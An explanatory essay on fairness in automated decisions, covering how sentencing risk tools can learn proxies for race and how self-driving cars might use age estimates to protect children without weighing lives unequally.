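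According to the mathematics magazine *Plus*, judges in England and Wales have since the late 1990s received reports that score an offender's risk of reoffending. A person could calculate that score by following a list of instructions. Newer tools can learn from past cases, and their designers can leave race out of the data. Davies and Douglas (2022) warn in *Learning to Discriminate* that such a tool may still learn a perfect proxy for race, a combination of other facts that matches it exactly.

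Suppose a city has two racial groups of equal size, with 90% of one group living in the north half and 90% of the other in the south. In police records, 40% of offenders in the first group and 20% in the second reoffend, partly because the police patrol the north more heavily. A tool that used race would give the groups average scores 20 points apart. A tool that used only where people live would score offenders at 38% in the north and 22% in the south. The groups' averages would then be 36.4% and 23.6%, almost 13 points apart. If each group lived entirely in its own half, the gap would be 20 points even without using race.

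Whether using a proxy for race is as bad as using race directly depends on why discrimination is wrong. If it is wrong because the decision-maker has contempt for a group, designers who sincerely tried to exclude race may not have committed that wrong. But the proxy is just as bad if discrimination is wrong because members of the group spend extra years in prison. Davies and Douglas conclude that on some views, using a perfect proxy is plausibly as wrong as explicit racial profiling. Designers also can't escape responsibility by blaming the data, an excuse Bigman called "extremely disturbing" in an interview for Endeavors' *Machine Morality* (2020).

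Designers could respond by removing neighbourhood, schooling and anything else that correlates with race, but a sentencing tool already has trouble getting an adequate picture of a crime. A court official who enters a burglary case can record the value of what the burglar took and the number of his previous convictions, but there may be no box to record that he returned everything the next morning and apologised. Adding boxes would capture more of what matters, but it would also take longer, give two officials more chances to describe the same crime differently, and provide more data from which the tool could learn a proxy for race. It could also make the recommendation harder to explain, and a defendant needs an explanation to appeal.

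A judge who has heard the whole case can notice what the form left out, which is one advantage courts have over self-driving cars. She needs to know which facts the tool received, or she may count the burglar's previous convictions twice, through the score and again in her own reasoning.

### Facts that protect people

Someone has to know each offender's group to discover the 13-point gap in the sentencing example. Designers should therefore withhold race from the tool but not from the people who check it. Hölzer makes a similar point about cars. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and training data may include too few of them. Engineers need to label the children in those data to improve detection, and they need separate results by body size and skin tone to find out whether the car misses some people more often than others.

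A car may also need to recognise children while it is driving. Bigman and Gray suggest that cars could treat people equally by ignoring age or not detecting it. That would work if a car only had to choose between victims, but it could be dangerous on an ordinary street, where a child is more likely than an adult to run into the road.

Suppose 10% of the pedestrians near a school are children. Each child has a 5% chance of stepping out as the car passes, and each adult has a 0.5% chance. A car that can't distinguish them will assign everyone the average chance, 0.95%. If it slows down only when the chance is above 2%, it will never slow down for a child, whereas a car that can recognise children will slow down for all of them. This protects children more without valuing their lives more, because the car would also slow down for an adult who was equally likely to step out.

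Designers can get this benefit by giving an age estimate to the software that predicts how people will move, but not to the software that decides how much each person's injuries count. This seems compatible with the German law as Hölzer describes it, since the ban covers weighing lives when the car can't avoid harming someone. The car could also estimate age from height and movement, without face recognition, and delete the estimate once it had passed the child.

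Physical frailty is harder to handle in this way. The same collision is more likely to kill a woman of 80 than a man of 30, but Geisslinger's harm formula gives them the same score. This is right if fairness means an equal chance of being hit. If it means an equal chance of being killed, the car should leave more space around the woman, so it needs to know roughly how old she is. But in an unavoidable crash, the same information would be a reason to hit the man, because he is more likely to survive. Geisslinger's software already changes how it calculates costs when no fully valid path is left, so designers could make it disregard age at that point and still protect the woman more whenever a car drives past her.
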